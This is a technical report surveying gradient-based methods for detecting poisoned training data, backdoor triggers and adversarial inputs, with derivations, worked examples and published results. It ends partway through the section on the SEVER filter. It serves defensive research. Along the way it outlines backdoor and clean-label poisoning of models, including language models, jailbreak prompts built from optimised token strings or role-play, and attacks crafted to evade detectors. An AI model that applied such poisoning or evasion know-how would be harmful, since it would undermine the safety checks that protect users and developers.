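# Gradient-based detection of poisoned training examples and adversarial inputs

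## Per-example gradients and the two detection problems

Gradient-based detection methods are used to find poisoned training examples, which an attacker plants or alters so that the trained model misbehaves, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker builds to make an already trained model fail. The methods all start from the gradient of the model's loss on a single example, which describes how training on that example would change the model. Defenders compute this gradient to clean a dataset before training, to trace a failure to the training data responsible, and to flag suspicious images or prompts during use.

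### The gradient of one example

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters; a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the right answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, move each parameter a small step against its derivative, and repeat. Each step normally averages the derivatives over a batch of examples, and what one example contributes to the average is its per-example gradient,

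$$g(z) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

a vector with one entry for each parameter in $\theta$. For a language model the example $z$ is a prompt together with an answer. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, take $\ell$ to be the mean cross-entropy over the answer's tokens (the word pieces that the model predicts one at a time), so the prompt shapes the prediction without adding to the loss.

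To see why this vector describes what the model would learn, take one step on $z$ with step size $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta\, g(z)$, and the loss on some other example $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta - \eta\, g(z)) \;\approx\; \eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z').$$

A positive dot product means training on $z$ also improves the model on $z'$, and a negative one means it makes the model worse on $z'$. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived this approximation and checked it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978. Summing these dot products over a training run gives influence scores, which estimate how much one training example changed a chosen behaviour.

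Setting $z' = z$ gives $\eta\,\|g(z)\|^2$, so the gradient's norm, or length, determines how much one step on an example lowers the loss on that example. These results hold for small steps of plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step, which changes the formula.

### The output layer

For the last weight matrix of the network the gradient has a form simple enough to work out by hand. Let $h$ be the model's internal state just before the output layer, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns it into scores $s = Wh$, one for each class or token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Write the correct label $y$ as a one-hot vector $e_y$, with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then $-s_y + \log\sum_c e^{s_c}$, and its derivative with respect to score $s_c$ is $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. Since $s_c$ depends on the entry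 $W_{c,d}$ only through $h_d$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W\, \ell = (p - e_y)\, h^\top.$$

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, set out the derivation in full. The first factor, $r = p - e_y$, is the error vector. The whole matrix is an outer product of error and state, and two facts follow from that:

$$\|\nabla_W \ell\| = \|r\|\,\|h\|, \qquad \nabla_W \ell \cdot \nabla_W \ell' = (r\cdot r')\,(h\cdot h').$$

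So the gradient's norm is the norm of the error vector times the norm of the state, and the dot product of two gradients is the dot product of their errors times the dot product of their states. The error vector's norm is at most $\sqrt 2$, which it reaches when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class.

Suppose a three-class model assigns a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.9 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for horse. With the correct label "cat", the error vector is $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$, of length 0.12. With the wrong label "dog", it is $(0.9, -0.95, 0.05)$, of length 1.31. The picture and the internal state are the same in both cases, so the gradient is also almost eleven times as long with the wrong label. The dot product of the two error vectors is $-0.135$, so a step on the mislabelled cat raises the loss on similar, correctly labelled cats. A second cat mislabelled in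 the same way has an error dot product of $+1.7$ with the first, so the two bad examples reinforce each other.

The timing of the measurement matters because the gradient almost vanishes once the model has fitted an example. At that point $p$ is close to $e_y$, whether the label was right or wrong. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) shows that the product of two error vectors shrinks towards zero at a quadratic rate as the model becomes confident of both labels. Garima and colleagues therefore advise against relying on checkpoints (copies of the parameters) saved after training has converged.

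A dot product also depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions, so one example with a very large loss can score highly against nearly every other example. Many methods therefore use the cosine, which is the dot product divided by both norms. In this report, "gradient similarity" refers to either measure.

In a language model, the outer product appears once per token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the token-level version, and the gradient for a whole answer is the average of these terms. The dot product of two answers' gradients is the average, over all pairs of tokens, of error agreement times state agreement. The gradient norm no longer splits into two factors, since the terms for different tokens can cancel. Other fully connected layers have the same structure, with the error signal from the layers above in place of $r$ and the layer's input in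 place of $h$. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) uses this structure to compute exact dot products without building the full gradients, which would take substantial resources on large models.

Similarity between full gradients can reflect the format of an answer more than its subject matter. Kim and colleagues rendered five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats each, such as true/false, four-option choice and structured text, and compared gradients from the layers between the input embeddings and the output layer. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same class of format had a cosine near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different classes of format had a cosine near zero. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A training example whose gradient resembles that of a known harmful answer may therefore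 share only its format.

### Poisoned data and adversarial inputs

Poisoning happens before or during training. In the simplest form, the attacker flips labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. Careless annotators do the same by accident, so researchers often test detectors on ordinary mislabelled examples first.

A backdoor attack trains a model to associate a trigger with the wrong label. In the standard method, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the attacker takes images from outside the target class, puts a small mark on them, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set. The mark is the only thing in these images that predicts their label, so the model learns to rely on it and behaves normally when it is absent. In one early demonstration, a small yellow sticker made a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a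 speed limit sign. In text, the trigger can be a meaningless string such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, also describes triggers that consist of a sentence's syntax or style and leave the text grammatical.

In a clean-label poison, the label or response looks correct to a reader. The Witches' Brew attack shows most clearly how such an example can still do harm. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images until their gradients point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's objective, such as misclassifying one particular photograph. The dot-product approximation above explains why ordinary training on the altered images then lowers the attacker's loss too.

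The output-layer formula gives a first idea of which poisons a gradient norm could expose. An example with a flipped label produces a large error vector until the model memorises it. A backdoor example also produces one until the model learns the trigger, which may happen early. A clean-label poison may never produce a large error, so a defender would have to look for it in the gradient's direction. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. No search through training data can detect model poisoning.

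Attackers can craft adversarial inputs without access to the training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds that are relevant here. In the first, the attacker optimises a perturbation to an image, limiting its size so that a person won't notice it, and the model misclassifies the image. The second is a jailbreak prompt, which makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some attackers attach an optimised string of tokens to the request, and others write a role-play to avoid the refusal. Attackers also use inputs with a backdoor trigger while the model is in use, but these work only if someone has poisoned the training set. One trigger works on almost any input, whereas attackers usually craft a perturbation for a single image.

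### What the defender has to work with

Before training, the defender has the whole dataset, and every example comes with a label or a response, so the loss is already defined. The defender also needs a model to compute gradients with, either an existing pretrained one or one trained on the suspect data. The defender does not know what the trigger is, or whether the data is poisoned at all, but sometimes has a small trusted dataset or a few examples of the behaviour to keep out.

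After an incident, the defender knows much more. The defender has a query (the output whose cause is in question), the trained model, its training data and perhaps some checkpoints, and uses the bad output in place of the label. The defender must still choose a behaviour measure, the number that represents the behaviour. This could be the loss on the whole response or the score of one answer token, and the two can lead to different training examples.

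While the model is in use, the defender has the model, a single input and very little time. The input has no label, so the defender must choose a target in order to compute a loss and its gradient. Options include the model's own top prediction, a uniform distribution over all classes, and, for a language model, a fixed reply.

The choice of target can reverse which input has the larger gradient. Suppose the model makes the confident prediction from before, $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, on one input and an unsure one, $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, on another. With the model's own top class as the target, the error lengths are 0.12 and 0.73, so the unsure input has the longer gradient if the states are of equal size. With a uniform target, the lengths are 0.69 and 0.08, so the confident input has the longer gradient. An altered image that the model misclassifies with great confidence would therefore have a small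 gradient norm when the target is the top class and a large one when the target is uniform.

The same reversal appears in the research literature. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) discusses two methods for detecting inputs of a kind absent from training. Both use the gradient of the loss against a uniform target. One is based on the expectation that unfamiliar inputs give large gradients, since the network would have to change a lot to fit them. The other, GradNorm, is based on the expectation that familiar inputs give large gradients. Igoe and colleagues tested a range of targets, norms and orders of averaging on six pairings of small image datasets. Mean AUROC, a ranking measure on which chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, ranged from 0.725 to 0.926 across the gradient scores. This range shows how much a detector's performance can depend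 on design choices unrelated to the input, but the tests used unfamiliar images rather than attacks, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks or perturbations.

All three situations require the model's weights. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface cannot compute any of these gradients.

### How to read a detection rate

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 180 examples for removal.

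| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 80 of 180, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.57. Although the detector flags only about 1% of the clean examples, more than half of the examples it flags are clean because clean examples far outnumber bad ones.

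These figures depend on where the defender sets the threshold. AUROC and AUPRC summarise the ranking over all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its chance level is the share of bad examples, 0.01 in this dataset. The difference matters when poison is rare. With 10 poisoned examples instead of 100 and the same error rates, the detector would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 101, so precision would drop to 7%. AUPRC would fall too, but AUROC would stay the same.

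Attack success rate, the measure the defender ultimately cares about, is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. For a backdoor, the attempts are test inputs that carry the trigger. A detector's recall does not necessarily predict this rate, because the poisoned examples the detector misses may or may not be enough to install the backdoor.

### Content, activations and gradients

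Gradient methods compete with detectors that need no loss. Some of these detectors examine only the content. ONION, a filter that Fendley and colleagues describe, looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent. This works well against an inserted "cf" but does little against a trigger made of ordinary syntax. Other detectors use activations, the internal states that the model computes from the input.

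The classic activation-based detector is spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*). The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the defender collects the internal states of all examples with that label, subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most (the top singular vector). Each example's score is the square of its component along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples thought possible, and retrains from scratch. A network that relies on the trigger should amplify it internally, so the poisoned examples form a second cluster away from the rest of their class. Raw pixels varied too much for this method to work, and the lengths of the internal states overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images.

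Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. In the worst run they list for their main network, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images with the target label "bird", a recall of 77%. Attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most other runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained. The published procedure removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in all, of which at most 250 can be poisoned, so its precision is at most 7%, although accuracy on clean test images did not suffer. The condition for the method's theoretical guarantee also becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer. Separation is guaranteed when the squared distance between the two cluster means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance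 within each cluster and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. This threshold is 120 times the variance bound when 5% of the class is poisoned, and 600 times when 1% is.

At the output layer, representation similarity compares $h$ with $h'$, while gradient similarity also compares $r$ with $r'$. This extra factor reflects how each input relates to its label. Two copies of a picture with different labels have identical internal states but very different gradients. The same is true of a prompt paired with a helpful answer and a harmful one, at least at the first token.

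Early evidence is mixed on whether the extra factor is worth the added computation. GradNorm's score is the size of the internal state times the distance of the predicted probabilities from uniform. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which introduced GradNorm, reported that this product detected unfamiliar images better than either factor alone. On smaller datasets, Igoe and colleagues found that the distance from uniform, which needs no gradient, did better than GradNorm on the output layer, with a mean AUROC of 0.935 against 0.906. A fair test of a gradient detector should therefore compare it with scores computed from the same model's probabilities and activations.

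## Gradient norm as a sign of a bad example

The simplest way to use per-example gradients is to compute their norms and treat the examples with the largest norms as suspect. At the output layer, if all the internal states have the same length, an example's gradient norm depends only on its error vector. A classifier with three classes is enough to show which bad examples this method can and cannot detect.

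| Example | Predicted probabilities | Label | Error length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, right label | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clear picture, wrong label | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2 | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Unclear picture, right label | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Unclear picture, wrong label | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 2 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Poisoned example the model has learned | (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 |

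The clear picture with the wrong label stands out, but the unclear picture with the wrong label is much harder to separate from the unclear picture with the right one. The error lengths of the two unclear pictures differ by only 17%, so the correctly labeled one could have the larger gradient norm if its internal state were slightly longer. A threshold low enough to catch the mislabeled one will also remove many hard but correct examples, which are often the most useful for training.

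The poisoned example that the model has already learned has the smallest gradient norm, about half that of the clear, correctly labeled picture. A large norm therefore identifies examples that contradict what the model has learned so far, but not poison it has already learned. In a later test on a language model with a conditional backdoor, gradient norm ranked the poisoned examples little better than chance.

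Ranking these five examples by loss gives the same order and requires no gradient. Any advantage of the gradient norm over the loss must come from the length of the internal state or from the layers below the output.

### Choosing a target when there is no label

For inputs without a label, the model's own top class and a uniform target rank confident and unsure predictions in opposite orders, and in a simple case the algebra shows exactly how. Suppose the model gives its top class the probability $a$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $C-1$ classes. The error lengths are then

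$$\|r_{\text{predicted}}\| = (1-a)\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}, \qquad \|r_{\text{uniform}}\| = \left(a-\tfrac1C\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}.$$

The two error lengths sum to $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$ whatever the value of $a$, so when one grows, the other shrinks by the same amount. With three classes the sum is 0.82. For the confident prediction in the table, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the error length is 0.02 with the predicted label and 0.79 with the uniform target. A detector should therefore treat long gradients as suspicious if it uses the predicted label, and short ones if it uses a uniform target.

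In this simple case, both lengths also contain the same information as the top probability $a$, which the model already outputs. This fits Igoe and colleagues' finding that the output term alone detected unfamiliar images better than GradNorm's full gradient.

Both targets are still in use. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025), which applies gradient norms to text retrieval, discusses GradNorm alongside GDScore. GDScore, a 2024 method, takes the predicted class as the label and uses the final layer's gradient to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. For language models there are other options, such as Gradient Cuff, which detects jailbreak prompts by measuring how steeply the model's tendency to refuse changes around a prompt.

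### Adversarial images with small gradients

The gradient norm computed with the predicted label should detect adversarial images that end up close to the boundary between two classes, where the model is unsure, and miss those pushed well past it. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018), an early study with results of both kinds, compared the gradients of ordinary inputs with those of attacked versions of the same inputs.

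They used six standard attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, in one step.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of the same sort. BIM-A stops as soon as the prediction flips, while BIM-B carries on for a set number of steps, here at most ten.
- JSMA changes one pixel at a time, picking the one that does most to raise the score of a class chosen by the attacker.
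- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.
- DeepFool approximates the class boundary by a flat surface and moves the image just across it.

Dhaliwal and Shintre used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR2 (their name for two randomly chosen classes from CIFAR-10) and DREBIN (Android apps). For CIFAR2, the table gives the average size of the change to an image (its Euclidean length over all pixels), then the share of attacked images whose gradient was longer than the original's. The last column gives the highest cosine between an image's gradient and that of any training example, which is their second measure, discussed later.

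| Attack | Size of change, CIFAR2 | Longer gradient, MNIST | Longer gradient, CIFAR2 | Lower top cosine, CIFAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.43 | 95% | 21% | 69% |
| BIM-A | 1.32 | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| BIM-B | 4.42 | 64% | 2% | 64% |
| JSMA | 3.66 | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| C&W | 2.01 | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 1.03 | 99% | 100% | 84% |

On CIFAR2, 98% of the BIM-B images had gradients no longer than those of the originals. Dhaliwal and Shintre's explanation is that the extra steps carry the image away from the boundary, into a region where a small change to the parameters hardly affects the loss. In terms of the error vector, the model has become confident of the wrong class, and with that class as the target there is little error left. (With the true label as the target, a confident mistake would give an error length near 1.4, so the result depends on using the predicted one.)

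Dhaliwal and Shintre describe BIM-B as the only exception, but their figures include others. FGSM images had longer gradients than their originals in only 21% of CIFAR2 cases. FGSM also made the largest changes on that dataset, so its single large step may have overshot the boundary in the same way. On the Android apps, none of the four attacks they could adapt produced a longer gradient in more than half of the cases. These results also compare each attacked image with its original, which a defender never has. A defender needs a threshold that works across all images, including clean ones that are hard to classify.

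### Direction instead of length

Dhaliwal and Shintre then dropped the norm and built their main detector from cosines. They had started from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example had more weight. Influence functions multiply one of the gradients by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. This inverse takes a lot of computation to approximate, so Dhaliwal and Shintre left it out. They found that on 1,000 MNIST training examples, the gradients with and without it pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine of 0.9998, but they checked this on only one small network.

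For an ordinary image, the highest cosine with any training example was close to 1. For attacked images, including those made with BIM-B, it was usually lower (last column of the table). The output-layer formula suggests why. The cosine of two gradients is the cosine of their error vectors times the cosine of their internal states. An attacked cat image that the network classifies as a dog has an error vector like those of the training dogs, but its internal state probably differs somewhat from theirs, so no training example matches it closely on both.

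The detector was a logistic regression on an image's cosines with a fixed set of training examples. Trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, it reached an AUROC of at least 99% for every attack on all three datasets. Dhaliwal and Shintre also trained it on all but one of the attacks and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy stayed above 97% on CIFAR2 and above 96% on MNIST, except for BIM-B on MNIST, where it fell to 78%. Other attackers optimised their images to evade a simpler version of the detector, which used thresholds on the norm and the highest cosine. Against them, AUROC was 87% to 96% on MNIST but only 50% to 59% on CIFAR2.

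It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from gradients. With two classes, as in CIFAR2 and the Android data, the error vector is always a multiple of $(1,-1)$, so the cosine between two error vectors is 1 if the labels agree and $-1$ if they differ. The cosine between two output-layer gradients is therefore the cosine between the representations, with its sign flipped if the labels differ. Dhaliwal and Shintre used gradients from the whole network, which might help, but they did not compare their detector with one based on cosines between representations.

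### GraN: the predicted label on a blurred copy

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) also uses the gradient norm, but computes the gradient on a slightly blurred copy of the image. The label in the loss is the class the network predicts for the original image.

This could make the norm useful in the case where it fails. Suppose an attacked image gets the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), where class 1 is wrong and class 2 is right. With class 1 as the label, the error length is 0.02. If the blur removes enough of the attacker's perturbation, the prediction for the blurred copy returns to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The label is still class 1, so the error length rises to 1.39. The copy is now a mislabelled example, the kind that the norm is best at detecting.

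For each layer, GraN records the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A logistic regression turns these sums into a probability that the network has misclassified the image. Lust and Condurache tested GraN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with networks of 5, 12 and 6 layers respectively. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was between 98.8% and 99.9% for FGSM, BIM-B, JSMA and C&W, but only 84.7% for BIM-A, whose images lie just past the decision boundary. On SVHN, it was at least 99% for the same four attacks and 91.9% for BIM-A. For ordinary mistakes on images that no attacker had altered, AUROC was between 89% and 93% on the three datasets.

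BIM-B, which evaded the plain norm in 2018, was thus among the easiest attacks for GraN to detect. The blur is one possible reason, and the logistic regression is another, because it can learn that unusually small norms are suspicious for a given attack. Lust and Condurache found that the blur improved performance but was not essential, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. They fitted a separate regression for each attack, on examples of that attack, and did not test GraN on attacks left out of its training. The figures therefore apply to a defender who already knows which attack to expect.

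Their main comparison was with local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, a detector that uses activations. It measures how an image's internal states are spaced relative to those of 100 training images. GraN did better in five of the seven tests on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and LID did better in all seven on MNIST. GraN was also far lighter: on CIFAR-10 it needed 35 extra parameters against 307,266, and took 0.5% of the time. (LID would be much faster if the defender stored the activations of the 100 images, but GraN would still take less than half as long.)

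Lust and Condurache don't compare GraN with a simpler detector that uses no gradients. They point out that the gradient calculation starts from the difference between the network's output and the predicted label. A defender could measure that difference directly on the blurred copy, with two forward passes. An existing method called feature squeezing does something similar, comparing the network's outputs on the original image and on simplified versions of it. GraN's results therefore show that blurring followed by gradients works on known attacks, but they don't show what the gradients contribute.

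### The uniform target and unfamiliar images

GradNorm uses a uniform target, so it doesn't rely on the model's own label. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* presents it as a detector of unfamiliar images, and the paper's main experiments include no adversarial attacks. The network was a 101-layer classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar images came from four collections of wildlife, scenes, places and textures. GradNorm's average AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for the next-best method, the energy score, which needs only the model's class scores. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, GradNorm also accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and the energy score accepted 71.0%.

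The same experiments also tested the predicted label instead of the uniform target. The ranking reversed, as expected from the algebra, but performance also became much worse. The share of scene images that got through at the same threshold was 48 percentage points higher. Why should the choice of target matter so much if the error lengths hold nearly the same information?

The other factor, the size of the internal state, probably explains this. Familiar images tend to have larger internal states as well as more confident predictions. With the uniform target, a familiar image also has a long error vector, so both factors make the product larger. With the predicted label, its error vector is short, which partly cancels the effect of the large state.

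Using the gradient for all parameters instead of only the last layer's lowered AUROC from 86.3% to 81.1%. AUROC was also lower for larger models. Among five models of different sizes, it went from 84.6% for the second smallest to 78.9% for the largest.

GradNorm is poorly suited to detecting the hardest adversarial images. If the model misclassifies an image with high confidence, GradNorm would tend to treat the image as familiar, unless the attack also shrank the model's internal state. It might flag attacked images near a decision boundary, along with clean images that the model classifies with low confidence.

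### Confounding labels

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose a target that the model could never have seen in training. Their "confounding label" marks every class as correct at once, a vector of ones. They paired it with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With the usual logistic function $\sigma$, which turns a single score into a probability, the error for class $c$ is

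$$r_c = \frac{\sigma(s_c) - 1}{C}.$$

Unlike the errors for the other two targets, this error depends on the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes every $\sigma(s_c)$. For example, the scores (4.59, 0, 0) and (1.59, −3, −3) both give the confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), but their error lengths against the vector of ones are 0.24 and 0.45. A confident adversarial image could therefore stand out if the attack shifted the overall level of the scores.

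Lee and colleagues instead expect an anomalous input to require larger changes to the model, because its learned features do not represent that input well. They record the squared gradient norm for each layer's weights and biases, and train a small two-layer network on these numbers to separate ordinary images from anomalous ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, attacked images had much larger gradient norms than clean ones in several layers, while the norms of the activations hardly differed.

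They tested six attacks on two networks. PGD is an iterative attack similar to BIM, IterLL pushes the image towards the class that the model rates least likely, and the "semantic" attack turns the image into its negative. The table compares the results for the ResNet with the best result from the competing methods, which were a confidence baseline, LID, and several versions of the Mahalanobis method. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the data.

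| Attack | Confounding labels, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.5% | 99.95% (Mahalanobis) |
| BIM | 96.2% | 100% (Mahalanobis) |
| C&W | 97.1% | 92.8% (Mahalanobis) |
| PGD | 95.8% | 76.0% (Mahalanobis) |
| IterLL | 98.2% | 92.1% (Mahalanobis) |
| Semantic | 90.2% | 86.3% (LID) |

Results on the second network, a DenseNet, ranged from 89.6% to 98.5%. The method's results vary less across attacks than those of its rivals, and it leads by a wide margin on PGD. Lee and colleagues note that Mahalanobis did best on the attacks for which its developers had already explored the settings, and suspect that it needs further tuning for the others. Their own detector needs no such tuning, but it must be trained on attacked images, and they report no test on an attack left out of training.

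Lee and AlRegib published an earlier version of this approach in 2020 and tested it on unfamiliar images. Its dependence on the training examples was already a problem. The GradNorm experiments included a copy of Lee and AlRegib's detector retrained with random noise in place of real unfamiliar images. At the usual threshold, this copy let through 15 percentage points more unfamiliar images than GradNorm did.

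The rationale also has limited support. If anomalous inputs require changes throughout the network, gradients from all layers should detect them better than the last layer's alone. Igoe and colleagues found little sign of this on small image datasets, where GradNorm had a mean AUROC of 0.892 using gradients from the whole network and 0.906 using only the last layer's. But that test combined all the layers into a single number, whereas Lee and colleagues keep them separate, so a useful pattern across layers could still exist.

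### What later evaluations found

By 2025, GradNorm was no longer the best method for detecting unfamiliar images. In results listed in *BootOOD* (2025) for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 72.8% for unfamiliar images similar to the training classes and 84.3% for more distant ones. Using the model's largest class score instead gave 82.9% and 91.1%. *RankOOD* (2025) lists false positive rates that match those in *BootOOD* to the second decimal, so the two sets of figures probably share a source and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

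*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) ran a broader test of 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ResNet-50, each trained with a different recipe. GradNorm was the only gradient-based detector tested. No detector was best for every recipe. Modern recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, often made detection worse. They compress the model's internal states and narrow the range of its top scores, which hurts detectors that rely on confidence or on particular activation patterns. GradNorm is vulnerable to both effects because its score is the product of confidence and activation size.

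In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores and grouped those that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. GradNorm entered the top group in only one setting, a vision transformer (an image model with the architecture of language models) trained on a reduced ImageNet and tested on very different images. Adding a simple filter that kept only the main directions of variation within the predicted class raised this from one top group to four. They found that gradient scores do relatively better when the internal states of each class are less tightly clustered. A defender would have to measure this on the actual model, since results may not carry over from one network to another.

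*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses the gradient to choose which features to remove, and its final score does not include the gradient's norm. The method takes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the internal features instead of the parameters, sets the 5% most sensitive features to zero, and estimates how far the scores would fall. High scores on unfamiliar images often depend on a few features, so removing these should lower the model's confidence more than it does on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUROC was 98.0%, compared with 94.6% for the energy score.

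For adversarial images, the most direct successor is Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, who look at the shape of a whole set of gradients. Their measure is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. One of their estimators uses the distances $T_1 < T_2 < \dots < T_k$ from a gradient to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

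In a high-dimensional cloud of points the nearest neighbours are all at similar distances, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. The detector adds the new image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images and measures how much the estimate changes. It detected between 92.7% and 100% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and between 85.4% and 95.3% on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

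Those rates come with many false alarms. The detector accepts an image only if its value lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it also flags about 20% of clean images. If 1% of inputs were attacks and it caught all of them, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

GradID's gradients also use the true label. In the experiments, an attacked image keeps the original's label, so a confident misclassification gives a large error. A deployed detector doesn't have the true label, and using the predicted label instead could make the separation much weaker. Razmjoo and colleagues report that a plain gradient-norm baseline often failed to separate batches of clean and attacked images, although true labels should have made this easy. They also describe GradNorm as treating large norms as the sign of an attack, when it actually treats small norms as suspicious.

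*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested its detector on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.982 on PGD and 0.972 on AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks that needs no manual tuning, but 0.880 on the much simpler FGSM. GraN scored higher on FGSM in 2020, but it used a different network and a regression fitted to that attack, so the two figures do not show which method is better. Of these results for adversarial images, only the 2018 tests against informed attackers cover attacks designed to evade the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that such attacks often get past detectors that had looked reliable.

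## Finding unusual gradients within a training set

A gradient norm is computed from one example at a time and can miss poison that the model has already learned. Comparing the gradients of many examples gives the defender more information. The methods below need no known example of the attack, but each depends on an assumption about how poisoned examples relate to the rest, and these assumptions conflict. Some methods assume that poisoned gradients resemble one another, while one assumes that they are unlike any others in their class.

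### Poison that pulls in one direction

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, start from the fact that poison harms a model only by moving its parameters. Their filter, SEVER, uses the same score as spectral signatures, but on gradients instead of internal states. In each round, it trains the model on all the remaining data and scores every example by

$$\tau_i = ((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v)^2,$$

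where $g_i$ is the example's gradient at the trained parameters, $\bar g$ is the mean gradient and $v$ is the direction along which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples with the highest scores and starts again.

A short calculation shows why a small group of poisoned examples should stand out. Training ends where the average gradient is close to zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the data and $\delta$ the length of the clean examples' average gradient at that point. A model fitted to the clean data alone would have $\delta = 0$, so $\delta$ measures the distortion that the poison causes. For the overall average to be zero, the poisoned examples' average gradient must point the opposite way and have length $(1-\varepsilon)\delta/\varepsilon$. The gap between the two groups then adds

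$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction, which is $99\,\delta^2$ when 1% of the data is poisoned.

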